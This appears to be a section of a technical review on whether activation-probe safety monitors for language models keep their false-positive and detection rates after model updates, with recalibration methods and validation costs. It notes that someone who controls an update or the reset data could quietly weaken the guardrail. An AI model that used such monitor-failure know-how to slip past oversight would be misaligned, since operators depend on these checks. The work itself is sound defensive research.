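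### Sixteen updates with the threshold left alone

Shire and Kim tested their frozen probes on 16 updates to open models of up to 9 billion parameters. Each probe was a logistic regression on the old model's activations, averaged over tokens, with a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts before the update.

The first phase covered seven updates. Six turned a base model, which is trained only to continue text, into a chat model, and the seventh replaced the base model Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B. Testing two of the seven on a second dataset as well brought the total to nine comparisons. The second phase covered nine more updates, mostly from one chat model to its successor or from one stage of a model's training to the next.

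The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine first-phase comparisons. In the second phase, it at least doubled in two comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The table shows seven of the 18 comparisons.

| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Detection before | Detection after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
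| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3% | 68.1% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37.1% | 42.7% | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first fine-tuning stage | 5.9 | 71.0% | 89.8% | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| Tulu 3 8B, last training stage | 0.9 | 82.8% | 81.4% | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

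The first row shows the rise from 1.01% to 15.12%. Its multiplier isn't exactly 15.12/1.01 because each multiplier is the average of the ratios from 1,000 ways of dividing the harmless prompts into calibration and test sets. Detection also rose in all ten comparisons where false alarms at least doubled, so an operator who measured only detection would think the update had improved the probe.

The last row is more worrying for safety. The probe lost half its detections, and the operator might not have noticed because false alarms almost disappeared, leaving users with less to complain about. Shire and Kim found only one such case among the 18, too few to show how common such cases are.

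The count of eight in nine is uncertain, because three of the eight were close enough to a doubling that dividing the prompts differently could have put them below it. Even with a looser threshold, set for a 5% target, six of the 18 rates still doubled or halved, and Mistral's rose about fivefold, to roughly a quarter of harmless prompts. The failure also occurred with a nonlinear probe, a small neural network whose false-positive rate at least doubled in seven of the nine first-phase comparisons.

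The two phases differ in more than the kind of update, so their results don't establish that turning a base model into a chat model breaks probes while later updates are mostly safe. In the first phase, both models received the bare text of each prompt, and the probe averaged over all of it. In the second, chat models received prompts in their usual format, with a template around the user's message, and the probe averaged over the message only. The phases also used partly different data, and the second was the only one in which Shire and Kim chose the updates by a rule fixed before they had any scores.

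How a probe pools tokens can even reverse the effect of an update. Updating the Llama 3 8B chat model to Llama 3.1 more than doubled the false-positive rate of a probe that averaged over the message, but cut the rate by at least half for a probe on the last token of the formatted prompt. The second probe also used a newly chosen layer and settings, so pooling may not be the only cause. Shire and Kim describe some independent evidence, from an anonymous study still under review, that updates to an already fine-tuned model move the threshold's false-positive rate less than updates to a base model do.

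### How a small shift multiplies false alarms

Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution. A threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If an update raises all the scores by $\delta$ standard deviations, the threshold is only $2.33-\delta$ above the new mean, and the false-positive rate becomes

$$1-\Phi(2.33-\delta),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $x$ standard deviations above its mean.

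| Shift in harmless scores, in standard deviations | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.04% |
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.27 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 3.4% |
| 1 | 9.2% |
| 1.3 | 15% |

An upward shift of about a quarter of a standard deviation in the scores of harmless prompts doubles the false-positive rate, and a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations produces the largest rise in the study. The scores of harmful prompts must have risen by a similar amount. If they are also normally distributed, raising detection from 39.6% to 79.1% takes a shift of about 1.1 of their own standard deviations. AUROC hardly changes when both groups' scores rise together.

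An update can also change how widely the scores spread. With $T$ the threshold and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ the new mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores, the rate is

$$1-\Phi\left(\frac{T-\mu_1}{\sigma_1}\right).$$

If the mean stays the same and the standard deviation grows by a quarter, the threshold is $2.33/1.25 \approx 1.86$ new standard deviations above the mean, and the probe flags 3.1% of harmless prompts. If the standard deviation shrinks by a fifth, the probe flags only 0.2%.

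Shire and Kim's model tracks both changes without assuming a normal distribution. It takes each harmless prompt's old score $x$, converts it to

$$\mu_1 + (x-\mu_0)\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0},$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the old mean and standard deviation, and counts how many converted scores reach the threshold. In the second phase, they compared the results with the real rates for 63 combinations of update and layer, using criteria fixed in advance. The model's change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 90% of them, against 73% for a version that tracks only the mean.

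Many of these rates had barely changed, so they were easy to match. Of the 22 that had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the full model matched 17 and the mean-only version matched nine. So the change in spread explains much of the change in false-positive rates. The model can't predict an update's effect in advance, because it calculates the false-positive rate on a set of prompts from the new scores of those same prompts.

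The content of the training data seems to affect how far the scores shift. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mitral 7B on general instructions and, separately, on a safety dataset. After 25 training steps, the false-positive rate at the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times its target with the general data and 21 times with the safety data. In both cases the average change in the activations was almost perpendicular to the probe's direction. But the change from the safety data was nearly twice as large and pointed slightly towards the harmful side, which was enough to move many harmless prompts over the threshold. Further training didn't make this worse. The comparison is tentative because each dataset had only one training run, but an operator shouldn't assume that a safety probe will perform the same after a safety update.

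### Does the ranking survive?

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, is more optimistic about reuse. Tsatsos used the 450 XSTest prompts to train probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each model, the developer's chat model and a distilled model. DeepSeek had made the distilled models by fine-tuning the base models on 800,000 examples produced with a stronger reasoning model.

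The AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on kinds of XSTest prompt held out of training, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench, a separate dataset. Yet the safety direction, which runs from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one, had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. If both classes had the same spread in every direction, the old probe would keep a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation between them after a rotation of $\theta$, or 82% at 35 degrees. On the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation was probably at right angles to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the score. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by comparable amounts.

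A large change in the activations can thus leave the ranking nearly intact, while a very small change can make the threshold unreliable. When Shire and Kim replaced Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B, a standard measure of similarity between the two models' activations stayed above 0.99 out of 1 at every layer, but the false-positive rate tripled.

A stable AUROC also doesn't mean that the probe was good to begin with. Tsatsos left the threshold at its default, a logit of zero, where the probe rates a prompt as equally likely to be safe or unsafe. On the original base models, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but aren't, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions. On the distilled models, they flagged 38% to 68% of the harmful-sounding prompts. Tsatsos didn't set the threshold for a target false-alarm rate, so these figures aren't comparable with a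 rise from 1%, but false alarms again increased while the AUROC stayed stable.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found that the ranking itself often gets worse. Duan trained probes for four tasks on two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, and applied them to 12 modified versions of the models. Some were quantised, which compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. Others were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small set of additional weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a compressed model.

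| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | −0.002 to −0.006 | 2% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

The percentages are shares of the 2,520 tested combinations of model, task, update, layer and training run. Merging the LoRA weights into the model made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the change in weights, not from how the operator runs the model.

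Quantisation looks fairly safe on this evidence, but AUROC can't show whether the original threshold still works. Shire and Kim cite another anonymous study in which pruning, which compresses a model by removing weights, reduced the share of prompts that a probe flagged at a fixed threshold.

How often probes got worse also depended heavily on the task. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, 36% for harmful prompts, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for the safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest. Two of the seven fine-tuned versions had learned to remove personal information from text, which may partly explain the 57% figure. Tsatsos also used XSTest, so the choice of task probably explains some of the difference from Duan's results.

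Layer choice may explain more of the difference between the studies' results. Tsatsos selected the best layer for each probe, as did Shire and Kim, while Duan averaged results over six layers, some of them early ones. Shire and Kim also saw AUROC fall by as much as 0.106 at other layers. The studies used different models, data and pooling too, and none varied these one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributes.

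Duan and Tsatsos both found that the information a probe needs usually survives an update. Duan found that probes retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Tsatsos found that, in all eight successor models, a newly trained probe ranked XSTest prompts better than the original probe had on the base model. The old probe fails because it no longer matches the new activations, so retraining should restore most of the lost performance.

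### Checks after an update

The simplest check is to run the stored harmless prompts through the new model and count how many score at or above the probe's threshold. It needs no new labels because the operator already knows these prompts are harmless. Shire and Kim tested this check against three alternatives on 156 combinations of comparison and layer from their first phase. They counted a combination as damaged if its false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved.

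| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC fell by at least 0.05 or ended below 0.70 | 2% | 100% |
| Any difference between old and new score distributions | 97% | 54% |
| False-positive rate estimated from the mean and spread of scores | 92% | 90% |
| False-positive rate counted on stored harmless prompts | 94% | 89% |

The first check applies Duan's criteria to labelled prompts that the operator has kept, and it misses almost everything. The second is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions, wherever it occurs. It raises many needless alarms because scores can change a lot in the middle of the range without more of them reaching the threshold.

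The estimate in the third row is calculated by putting the mean and standard deviation of the stored prompts' scores into the normal formula above. Its advantage is using all 1,000 scores, whereas the count depends on the roughly ten that reach a 1% threshold, a number that varies by about three by chance. The two methods did about equally well, so most operators might as well use the count.

Ordinary prompts aren't enough for either check. When Shire and Kim replaced Microsoft's Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini, the false-positive rate on general harmless prompts rose by only 17%, but the probe flagged the harmless prompts in XSTest 2.2 times as often. A clinic or security company therefore needs to store hard negatives from its own field and measure the false-positive rate on them separately.

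Harmless prompts also can't show whether the probe still detects harm. When Mistral's detection rate halved, an operator could have seen from the drop in false alarms that something had changed, but would have needed labeled harmful prompts to measure the remaining detection rate. Operators can reuse any they kept from the original validation.

### Resetting, realigning and refitting

If the false-positive rate has changed, the operator can score the stored harmless prompts on the new model and use those scores to choose a new threshold. This requires no new labels, but it takes as many harmless prompts as setting the original threshold did, and they must come from the population that the guardrail will face. In all nine first-phase comparisons, resetting the threshold brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target.

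It doesn't necessarily bring detection back. Suppose harmful scores averaged 3 standard deviations above harmless ones before an update and average only 2 above them afterwards, with the same spread in both groups. A threshold reset to 1% false positives gives these results:

| | False-positive rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| After the update and reset | 1% | 37% | 0.92 |

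The false-positive rate is the same in both rows because the reset uses only harmless prompts. The actual losses in Shire and Kim's first phase were smaller. For the Mistral chat model, detection fell from 40% before the update to 35% after the reset on one dataset, and from 71% to 63% on the other. In the remaining comparisons, detection stayed about the same or rose.

Duan's results are less reassuring. At a false-positive rate of 1%, detection fell by a median of 10 percentage points for harmful prompts and 12 for high-stakes ones, although the median AUROC losses were only 0.024 and 0.014. The detection figures are rough because each test set had at most about 150 harmless prompts, so a 1% false-positive rate depends on one or two of them.

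Some operators may prefer to reset the threshold from live traffic, which avoids storing prompts. They could set it so that the probe flags the same share of traffic as before the update. This works only if harmful requests stay as common as they were. When Shire and Kim raised harmful prompts from 1% to 5% of simulated traffic, the additional high scores pushed the threshold up, and detection fell to between 21% and 32%.

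Another method re-estimates the average and spread of each activation component from live traffic but keeps the threshold unchanged. Its false-positive rates were 5 to 24 times the target, because live traffic contains far fewer harmful prompts than the balanced data used to train the probe. Someone who can tamper with an update or with the data used for a reset can also weaken a guardrail undetected by these checks, so operators have to control access to both.

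Realignment changes the activations instead of the threshold. The operator runs the same unlabelled texts through both models and fits a map $A$ that brings each new activation close to the old one. The old probe then scores $A h_{\text{new}}$. Duan tried this on 111 cases that needed repair. In all of them, the map recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought it back above 0.70, which was Duan's criterion for a repair. For personal information, AUROC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

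Shire and Kim tested the same idea at a fixed threshold. With a general linear map, the false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine first-phase comparisons, and with a map restricted to rotations and reflections it was off in six. The two results are compatible, since a map can restore the ranking without returning the scores to their old level. An operator who realigns a probe therefore still has to measure its false-positive rate and may need to reset the threshold.

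A probe could also use coordinates that change less when the model does. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each activation by its angles to the activations of a few hundred fixed texts, called anchors:

$$s(h,a_i)=\arccos\left(\frac{h\cdot a_i}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert a_i\rVert}\right).$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of the $i$-th anchor in the same model. After an update, the operator runs the anchors through the new model, which requires no labels. If the update rotated every activation in the same way, the angles, and therefore the probe's scores, would not change. Real updates don't do exactly this, but in tests on Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned to refuse requests, these anchored probes held up better than standard ones. According to Shire and Kim, the standard probes lost 5.1 to 9.7 points of AUROC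 in the LoRA tests, averaged over layers, which is closer to Duan's losses than to their own.

Bakker and Louizos also moved anchored probes between unrelated models. For detecting unsafe answers to BeaverTails prompts, the probes' AUROC was 0.949 on the model they were trained on and 0.864 when moved to another model in the group used for development. It was 0.575 on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model from outside the group, but that model gave so few unsafe answers that the figure is very uncertain. Probes that predict whether a model will solve a mathematics problem failed more clearly. When moved to GPT-OSS, they were barely better than chance at 0.524, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached about 0.785. Detection at a 10% false-positive rate fell more than AUROC did, and Bakker and Louizos don't report false-positive rates for a threshold carried over from one model to another.

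Refitting is the most dependable way to restore the ranking, and the only one of these repairs that needs labelled examples of both kinds. It may help little when only the threshold has moved. In Shire and Kim's tests, refitting changed AUROC by a median of 0.002. To refit a probe that screens requests, the operator can run the old labelled requests through the new model without labelling anything new. Refitting a probe that judges answers takes more work, because the new model writes different answers and someone has to label them. Either way, the refitted probe produces new scores, so the old threshold no longer applies.

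## What validation in a new domain involves and what it costs

Whether a deployer reuses a probe, resets its threshold or refits it, the deployer needs to know the false-positive rate and the detection rate on local traffic. What counts as a good result depends on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose a company's assistant receives 200,000 requests a day, one in 10,000 of them harmful, and its probe detects 90% of the harmful ones. The probe then catches 18 of the 20 harmful requests each day. If $\pi$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is

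$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}.$$

| False-positive rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Alarms that are right | Review time at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 | about 2,000 | 0.9% | 168 hours |
| 0.1% | 18 | about 200 | 8% | 18 hours |
| 0.009% | 18 | 18 | 50% | 3 hours |

To clear each day's alarms, the company would need 28 people reviewing for six hours a day at 1%, and three people at 0.1%. Better detection would hardly help, since a probe that caught all 20 harmful requests at a 1% false-positive rate would still be right in only 1% of its alarms. (The table keeps detection at 90% throughout, but in practice a stricter threshold also catches less.)

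A full validation would have ten steps.

| Step | What it can catch |
|---|---|
| Define the decision, the unit and the cost of each error | Error rates that suit some other use |
| Sample local traffic, hard negatives and harmful cases | Shortcuts that work only on the original data |
| Have experts label the cases and measure their agreement | Unclear rules, and requests that the text alone can't settle |
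| Run lexical, text-classifier and prompted-model baselines | A test that is too easy, or a probe that adds nothing |
| Test the probe and threshold unchanged | A shifted threshold or a worse ranking |
| Report results by user group, language and input length | Failures hidden by the average |
| Reuse, reset, retrain, demote or reject the probe | A probe in a role it can't fill |
| Run a shadow deployment | Differences between the test data and live traffic |
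| Commission independent red-teaming | Misses when users adapt to the guardrail |
| Set triggers for retesting | Later changes in the model, the users or the rules |

### Settling the decision before the test

Gao asks testers to fix eight things in advance: the probe's target, the rival classifiers, the information available to them, what counts as a separate case, when scoring happens, the unit that an alarm interrupts, the source of the threshold, and the costs. Changing any of these changes the claim, and the old evidence supports the new claim only if the tester can justify applying it.

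The right threshold depends on the consequences of false alarms and missed requests. Suppose a looser threshold would raise the company's false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1% and its detection rate from 90% to 95%. Each day, it would catch one more harmful request and raise 1,800 more false alarms. If alarms go to reviewers, they would spend 150 more hours a day checking them. If alarms block users, the company would refuse 1,800 more legitimate requests a day. A company screening for help with weapons might accept this, but one screening for spam wouldn't. Before seeing any results, the company should write down the highest error rates it can accept, because afterwards it will be tempted to accept whatever rates it got.

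### Sampling and labelling

The harmless traffic used to set thresholds should come from the service itself. Tehabsim and colleagues set their linear probes' thresholds on Dolly to flag 5% of harmless prompts, but on WildChat the probes flagged 15% to 26%. Thresholds carried over better, though not exactly, between WildChat and ToxicChat, the two collections of real users' messages. For another activation-based detector, they found that the small size of the Dolly calibration set didn't explain the problem. A deployer with no traffic yet should therefore start with real conversations from a similar service rather than a larger set of tidy instructions like Dolly's.

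Experts need to label only a small part of a random sample of traffic. In 10,000 requests, about one will be harmful, and a probe with a 0.1% false-positive rate will flag about ten harmless ones. Experts need to label only the flagged requests to estimate the false-positive rate, and only the highest-scoring ones to set a threshold. With ten false alarms in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 0.05% to 0.18%, or roughly 100 to 370 false alarms a day for the company.

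Testers need a separate sample of hard negatives. If hard negatives make up 1% of the company's traffic and the probe flags a fifth of them, they alone cause 400 false alarms a day, twice what the company had planned for. People who do the work in question should supply the hard negatives, preferably with some harmful counterparts on the same subjects. Testers also have to keep near-copies of the same request from appearing in both the training and the test data. In Gao's refusal test, 207 of the 969 distinct test requests also appeared in the official training set.

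Two experts should then label each difficult case independently. The share of cases on which they agree can mislead when one label is rare. Two people who each mark a random 1% of requests as harmful will agree on 98% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The two random labellers get a kappa of about zero. If two experts each mark 75 of 200 requests as harmful and agree on 170, chance agreement is 53%, observed agreement is 85% and kappa is 0.68. The 30 disagreements are worth reading before anyone blames the probe for errors, because they may come from a vague rule or from requests whose harmfulness depends on who is asking.

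Automated labels are a poor substitute for human ones. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 model answers that an automated judge had labeled harmful, and only three met their stricter criterion of giving actionable help.

### Harmful examples are the bottleneck

If a probe catches 90 of 100 harmful test requests, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 82% to 95%. At those rates, the company would miss as few as one harmful request a day or as many as three or four.

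| Harmful examples | Detected | 95% interval for detection | Misses a day, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 68–99% | 0.2–6.3 |
| 50 | 45 | 78–97% | 0.7–4.4 |
| 100 | 90 | 82–95% | 1.0–3.5 |
| 200 | 180 | 85–94% | 1.2–3.0 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88–92% | 1.6–2.4 |

Finding 100 harmful requests by labelling random traffic would take about a million labels. At 30 seconds each, that is 8,300 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. Even if labellers wrongly marked only one harmless request in 1,000 as harmful, they would flag about 1,000 harmless requests along with the 100 harmful ones, and someone would have to recheck all 1,100.

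Testers therefore look where harmful requests are more common, such as among user complaints, suspended accounts and requests that a classifier scored highly. This enriched sampling saves a lot of work, but it favours the kinds of harm that people or classifiers already notice.

Suppose the company takes five days of traffic, a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its probe flags 90 of the harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones. If experts label only the flagged requests, the detection rate will appear to be 100%, because they won't see the ten harmful requests the probe missed. If they then label a random 10,000 of the roughly 999,000 requests the probe passed, they will probably find none of those ten. But finding none in 10,000 is compatible with up to 0.03% of the passed requests being harmful, or 300 misses. On this evidence, the true detection rate could be anywhere from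 23% to 100%.

A second classifier can lower the upper end of the range for the probe's detection rate. If a prompted language model ranks the passed requests, and experts find eight harmful ones among its top 5,000, the probe's detection rate in that traffic can't exceed 90/98, or about 92%. The lower end barely changes, because nobody has reviewed most of the other 994,000 requests.

To combine samples taken at different rates, testers weight each harmful request by the number of requests it represents. If $p_i$ is the chance that request $i$ entered the labelled sample, the estimated detection rate is

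$$\hat d=\frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{detected}}1/p_i}{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{harmful}}1/p_i}.$$

Weighting the sample removes the bias but makes the estimate extremely unstable. If a random sample of 10,000 from the remaining 994,000 requests contained one harmful request, that request would count as about 99 and cut the estimate from 92% to 46%.

*CorrectGuard* (2026) trains models to predict whether a guardrail's decision is correct. These models still ranked decisions well on unfamiliar datasets, but their confidence differed from their accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average, even for the best combination of model and guardrail. A model like this could help choose which requests experts label, but its estimate of the error rate couldn't replace their labels.

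Testers can also write harmful requests, or have a language model write them. This gives them as many examples as they want, including kinds of harm that haven't yet appeared in the traffic. The writers can bias the sample, since their requests may be plainer than those of someone trying to avoid attention, or may share a style that a probe can learn. Several people should each write both harmful and harmless requests, so that style doesn't reveal the label. Testers should report results on written and real requests separately, because a pooled detection rate would mostly depend on the proportion of each.

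Adding written examples to the guardrail itself can also weaken detection. Tehabsim and colleagues tested a detector that compares a prompt's activations with 1,600 stored examples. On Llama-3, replacing 200 of the stored examples with ones resembling a single family of jailbreaks raised detection of that family from 0.2% to 100% but lowered average detection of the eleven other families from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of the chosen family and reduced the average for the others from 47% to about 10%. After adding examples of one kind of harm, a developer therefore has to test all the others again.

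### Testing the probe unchanged

The company should first run the probe unchanged, with its original threshold. Adjusting it first would hide whether the original probe transfers and use up data needed for an independent test. Gao's procedure finalizes the probe, the text-based comparators and the thresholds before anyone opens the test set. It then uses the test set only once and keeps cases where the run failed.

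The baselines should be tested on the same requests as the probe. If a lexical baseline does as well as the probe, the test may be too easy, or a word filter may be enough. Comparing the probe with a text classifier shows whether the probe is less accurate in exchange for using less compute. If a prompted language model fails on the same requests as the probe, the experts should check whether the text contains enough information to classify them.

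A developer may offer scores calibrated as probabilities, so that 90% of the texts with a score of 0.9 are harmful. Calibration doesn't set the false-positive rate, which depends on how many harmless texts reach that score. *E-valuator* (2025) reports that recalibrating a verifier's scores this way and using the desired false-positive rate as the threshold didn't keep false positives within that rate.

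The company should then break the results down by user group, language, input length and type of harm, because an overall rate can hide a problem in one category. In Gao's AgentDojo test, the text monitor's false-alarm rate at the 5% setting was 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks in the messaging program Slack. The Slack figure comes from two false alarms in 14 cases, which gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 43%. The company should report such intervals so that readers don't take a figure like 14.3% for a precise measurement.

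Reliable figures for many groups take a lot of data. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated how many examples are needed for an 80% chance of being able to certify that at most 10% of the decisions a system acts on are wrong.

| Groups to certify together | True error rate | Examples needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
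| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

Adding groups only moderately increases the number of examples needed per group, although fifty groups still need 22,500 in total. The number increases much more when the true false-positive rate is close to the limit, so the company will find it hard to certify a probe whose rate is only just acceptable. Merging groups reduces the number of examples needed, but Priye and colleagues advise keeping groups separate where law, fairness or the use of the results requires it.

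Tests of this kind usually treat every example as independent. But 50 harmful requests written by one person provide less information than 50 written by different people, so the real confidence interval is wider than the calculated one. A tester with enough data could account for this by using mixed models, which are statistical models that separate sources of variation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes them in its report AI 800-3.

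### Choosing what to do with the probe

| Result on local data | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| Both error rates are within the limits | Reuse the probe and threshold |
| The ranking is good but the false-positive rate is wrong | Reset the threshold, then test on fresh data |
| The ranking is poor but a probe trained on local data works | Retrain and set a new threshold |
| Detection is good only with many false alarms | Demote the probe to the first stage of a cascade |
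| A cheap baseline does as well, or no probe ranks requests usefully | Reject it |

When resetting a threshold, the obvious method is to choose the one that gives the desired rate on the calibration set. Tong and colleagues tried this on 1,000 simulated datasets with a limit of 5%, and in only about half of them was the true false-positive rate below the limit. Cross-validation didn't help. They instead calculate how likely a threshold is to exceed the limit. If $k$ of $m$ harmless calibration scores lie above the threshold, the chance that its true rate is higher than $\alpha$ is at most

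$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{m}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{m-i}.$$

With 10,000 harmless requests and a false-positive limit of 0.1%, the obvious threshold is one that ten of the requests score above, and there is about a 58% chance that its true false-positive rate exceeds the limit. To get that chance below 5%, the company needs a threshold that at most four requests score above, which will miss more harmful requests. For one family of jailbreaks, Tehabsim and colleagues found that a detector caught 11% at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%, so it makes sense to measure detection at several neighbouring thresholds.

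A company can also set a threshold to limit misses. Methods that choose a threshold so that a stated error rate stays within a limit go by the name of risk control, and *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* describes them for both false alarms and misses. For an average limit $\varepsilon$ on the miss rate, the threshold may miss $M$ of $n$ harmful calibration examples only if

$$\frac{M+1}{n+1}\le\varepsilon.$$

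If the limit on missed harmful cases is 10%, a probe tested on 100 harmful examples may miss at most nine, or only four if the guarantee must hold with 95% confidence. A probe that catches 90 of the 100 therefore can't guarantee 90% detection. With too few examples, the method stops being useful. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a study of safety checks on agents, notes that if the limit is below about $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of examples, the only rule that meets it is to block everything.

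A team with fewer examples than the minimum can instead assume that the scores follow a particular distribution. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) describes a dataset with 31 cases of mesothelioma, a cancer, when a 5% limit would require 59. It uses linear discriminant analysis, which assumes that the data in each class follow a normal distribution. A guardrail's threshold depends on the most extreme scores, and a small dataset has too few of these to test that assumption well.

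Choosing a threshold carefully can limit false alarms, but it can't make a weak classifier strong. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, false alarms stayed within the set limits on both safety datasets. A classifier trained for the task caught nearly all harmful answers on one dataset, while a general text guardrail caught less than 80% on the other.

A probe that raises too many false alarms on its own can still be useful as a first filter. Suppose the company runs it at a 1% false-positive rate and sends the 2,018 daily alarms to a second classifier that keeps 95% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. About 17 true and 100 false alarms would remain each day, and reviewing them would take less than ten hours. The overall detection rate would be 85.5%, if the second classifier performs as well on requests the probe has flagged as it did in its own tests.

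### Shadow deployment, red-teaming and retesting

Tests on stored data can't confirm that the calibration data resemble the live traffic. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, states that its experiments can't verify this assumption. A shadow deployment checks it directly. In two weeks the company would record about 2.8 million decisions and learn how many alarms to expect on weekdays, at weekends and from each group of users. Reviewing a random 500 alarms would show roughly what share of them are correct. As in Anthropic's shadow deployment, the company wouldn't see which cases the classifier missed.

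People who did not build the guardrail should red-team it to look for those misses. Tehabsim and colleagues used published jailbreaks that nobody had adapted to their detectors, so their detection rates may be higher than they would be against a determined attacker. A red team's success rate is not a miss rate for ordinary traffic, because red-teamers choose and repeat what works. Red-teaming mainly produces a list of failures to fix, and the company should keep some of them out of training to test the fixes.

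After launch, the company should retest when it changes the model, the hidden instructions, the rules, the user groups or the languages it serves. It should also retest when the number of alarms changes abruptly, but the alarm count can reveal a rise in false alarms more easily than a rise in missed harmful requests. If detection fell from 90% to 45%, daily alarms would drop only from 218 to 209, well within normal variation. To notice such a fall in detection, the company has to run a stored set of harmful requests through the guardrail regularly. Shire and Kim found cases in which someone who controlled a model update got past the checks that need no harmful examples. A stored set covering every category of harm under attack exposed all of these cases, though Shire and Kim added this test after seeing the other results.

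Live monitoring alone may detect problems too slowly. Priye and colleagues simulated a rule change, in which the inputs stayed the same but the correct decision for some of them changed. When the change was small, their monitoring detected it within 2,000 checks only about 11% of the time. In another test, requests outside the system's scope rose to 30% of traffic, and the system's accuracy on the requests it acted on fell to 75%, below its 90% target. Correcting for the new mix of requests brought accuracy back to the target, but the system then acted on less than half of the traffic.

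*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) describes a useful temporary measure for models that can decline to answer. When an input looks unfamiliar or a monitor detects a shift, the system switches to the more cautious of two thresholds until better evidence is available. A guardrail that blocks users would refuse more legitimate requests under this rule, so it should send the additional alarms to reviewers instead of blocking those requests.

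### Hours of work, and the cost of skipping it

The table estimates the labelling work for the company. Two experts spend five minutes each on a difficult case, and a third spends ten minutes on the 15% of cases where they disagree.

| Task | Amount | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Write and try out the labelling rules | two experts, 20 hours each | 40 |
| Label hard negatives | 600 | 115 |
| Screen suspicious traffic for harmful requests | 3,000 at 2 minutes, one in 20 harmful | 100 |
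| Write harmful requests | 150 at 20 minutes | 50 |
| Label the real and written harmful requests | 300 | 58 |
| Label top-scoring requests from random traffic | 100, no third expert | 17 |
| Review alarms from the shadow deployment | 500, one expert | 42 |

The total is about 420 hours, excluding engineering and red-teaming. Three red-teamers working for two weeks would add 240 hours. The yield of one in 20 is the least certain assumption, and at one in 100 the screening alone would take 500 hours. Still, the company would spend 420 hours reviewing alarms in 23 days at a 0.1% false-positive rate, or in two and a half days at 1%.

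Suppose the company skips validation and hires three reviewers for the expected 218 alarms a day, but the real false-positive rate is 0.3%, three times the expected rate. An error of this size is realistic, since the linear probes of Tehabsim and colleagues exceeded their 5% target by factors of about 2.5 to 5. The reviewers then get 618 alarms a day and can clear about a third. If they choose at random, they reach about six of the 18 true alarms, so they act on only 30% of harmful requests even though the probe detects 90%. If the company automatically blocks flagged requests instead, it refuses about 600 legitimate requests a day, or 219,000 a year.

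If detection fell to 45% without anyone noticing, the company would miss 11 harmful requests a day instead of two, or about 4,000 a year instead of 730.

The company may also have promised a client that its guardrail detects 90% of harmful requests. An auditor would ask whose requests that figure was based on, which model version and threshold the company used, and how many harmful examples it had. The company can't answer those questions about its own service from the developer's original test. The amount of money these failures cost is harder to estimate, because Gao measured neither the burden of review nor the harm from blocking. A company would have to estimate both from its own records.

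### What official guidance offers

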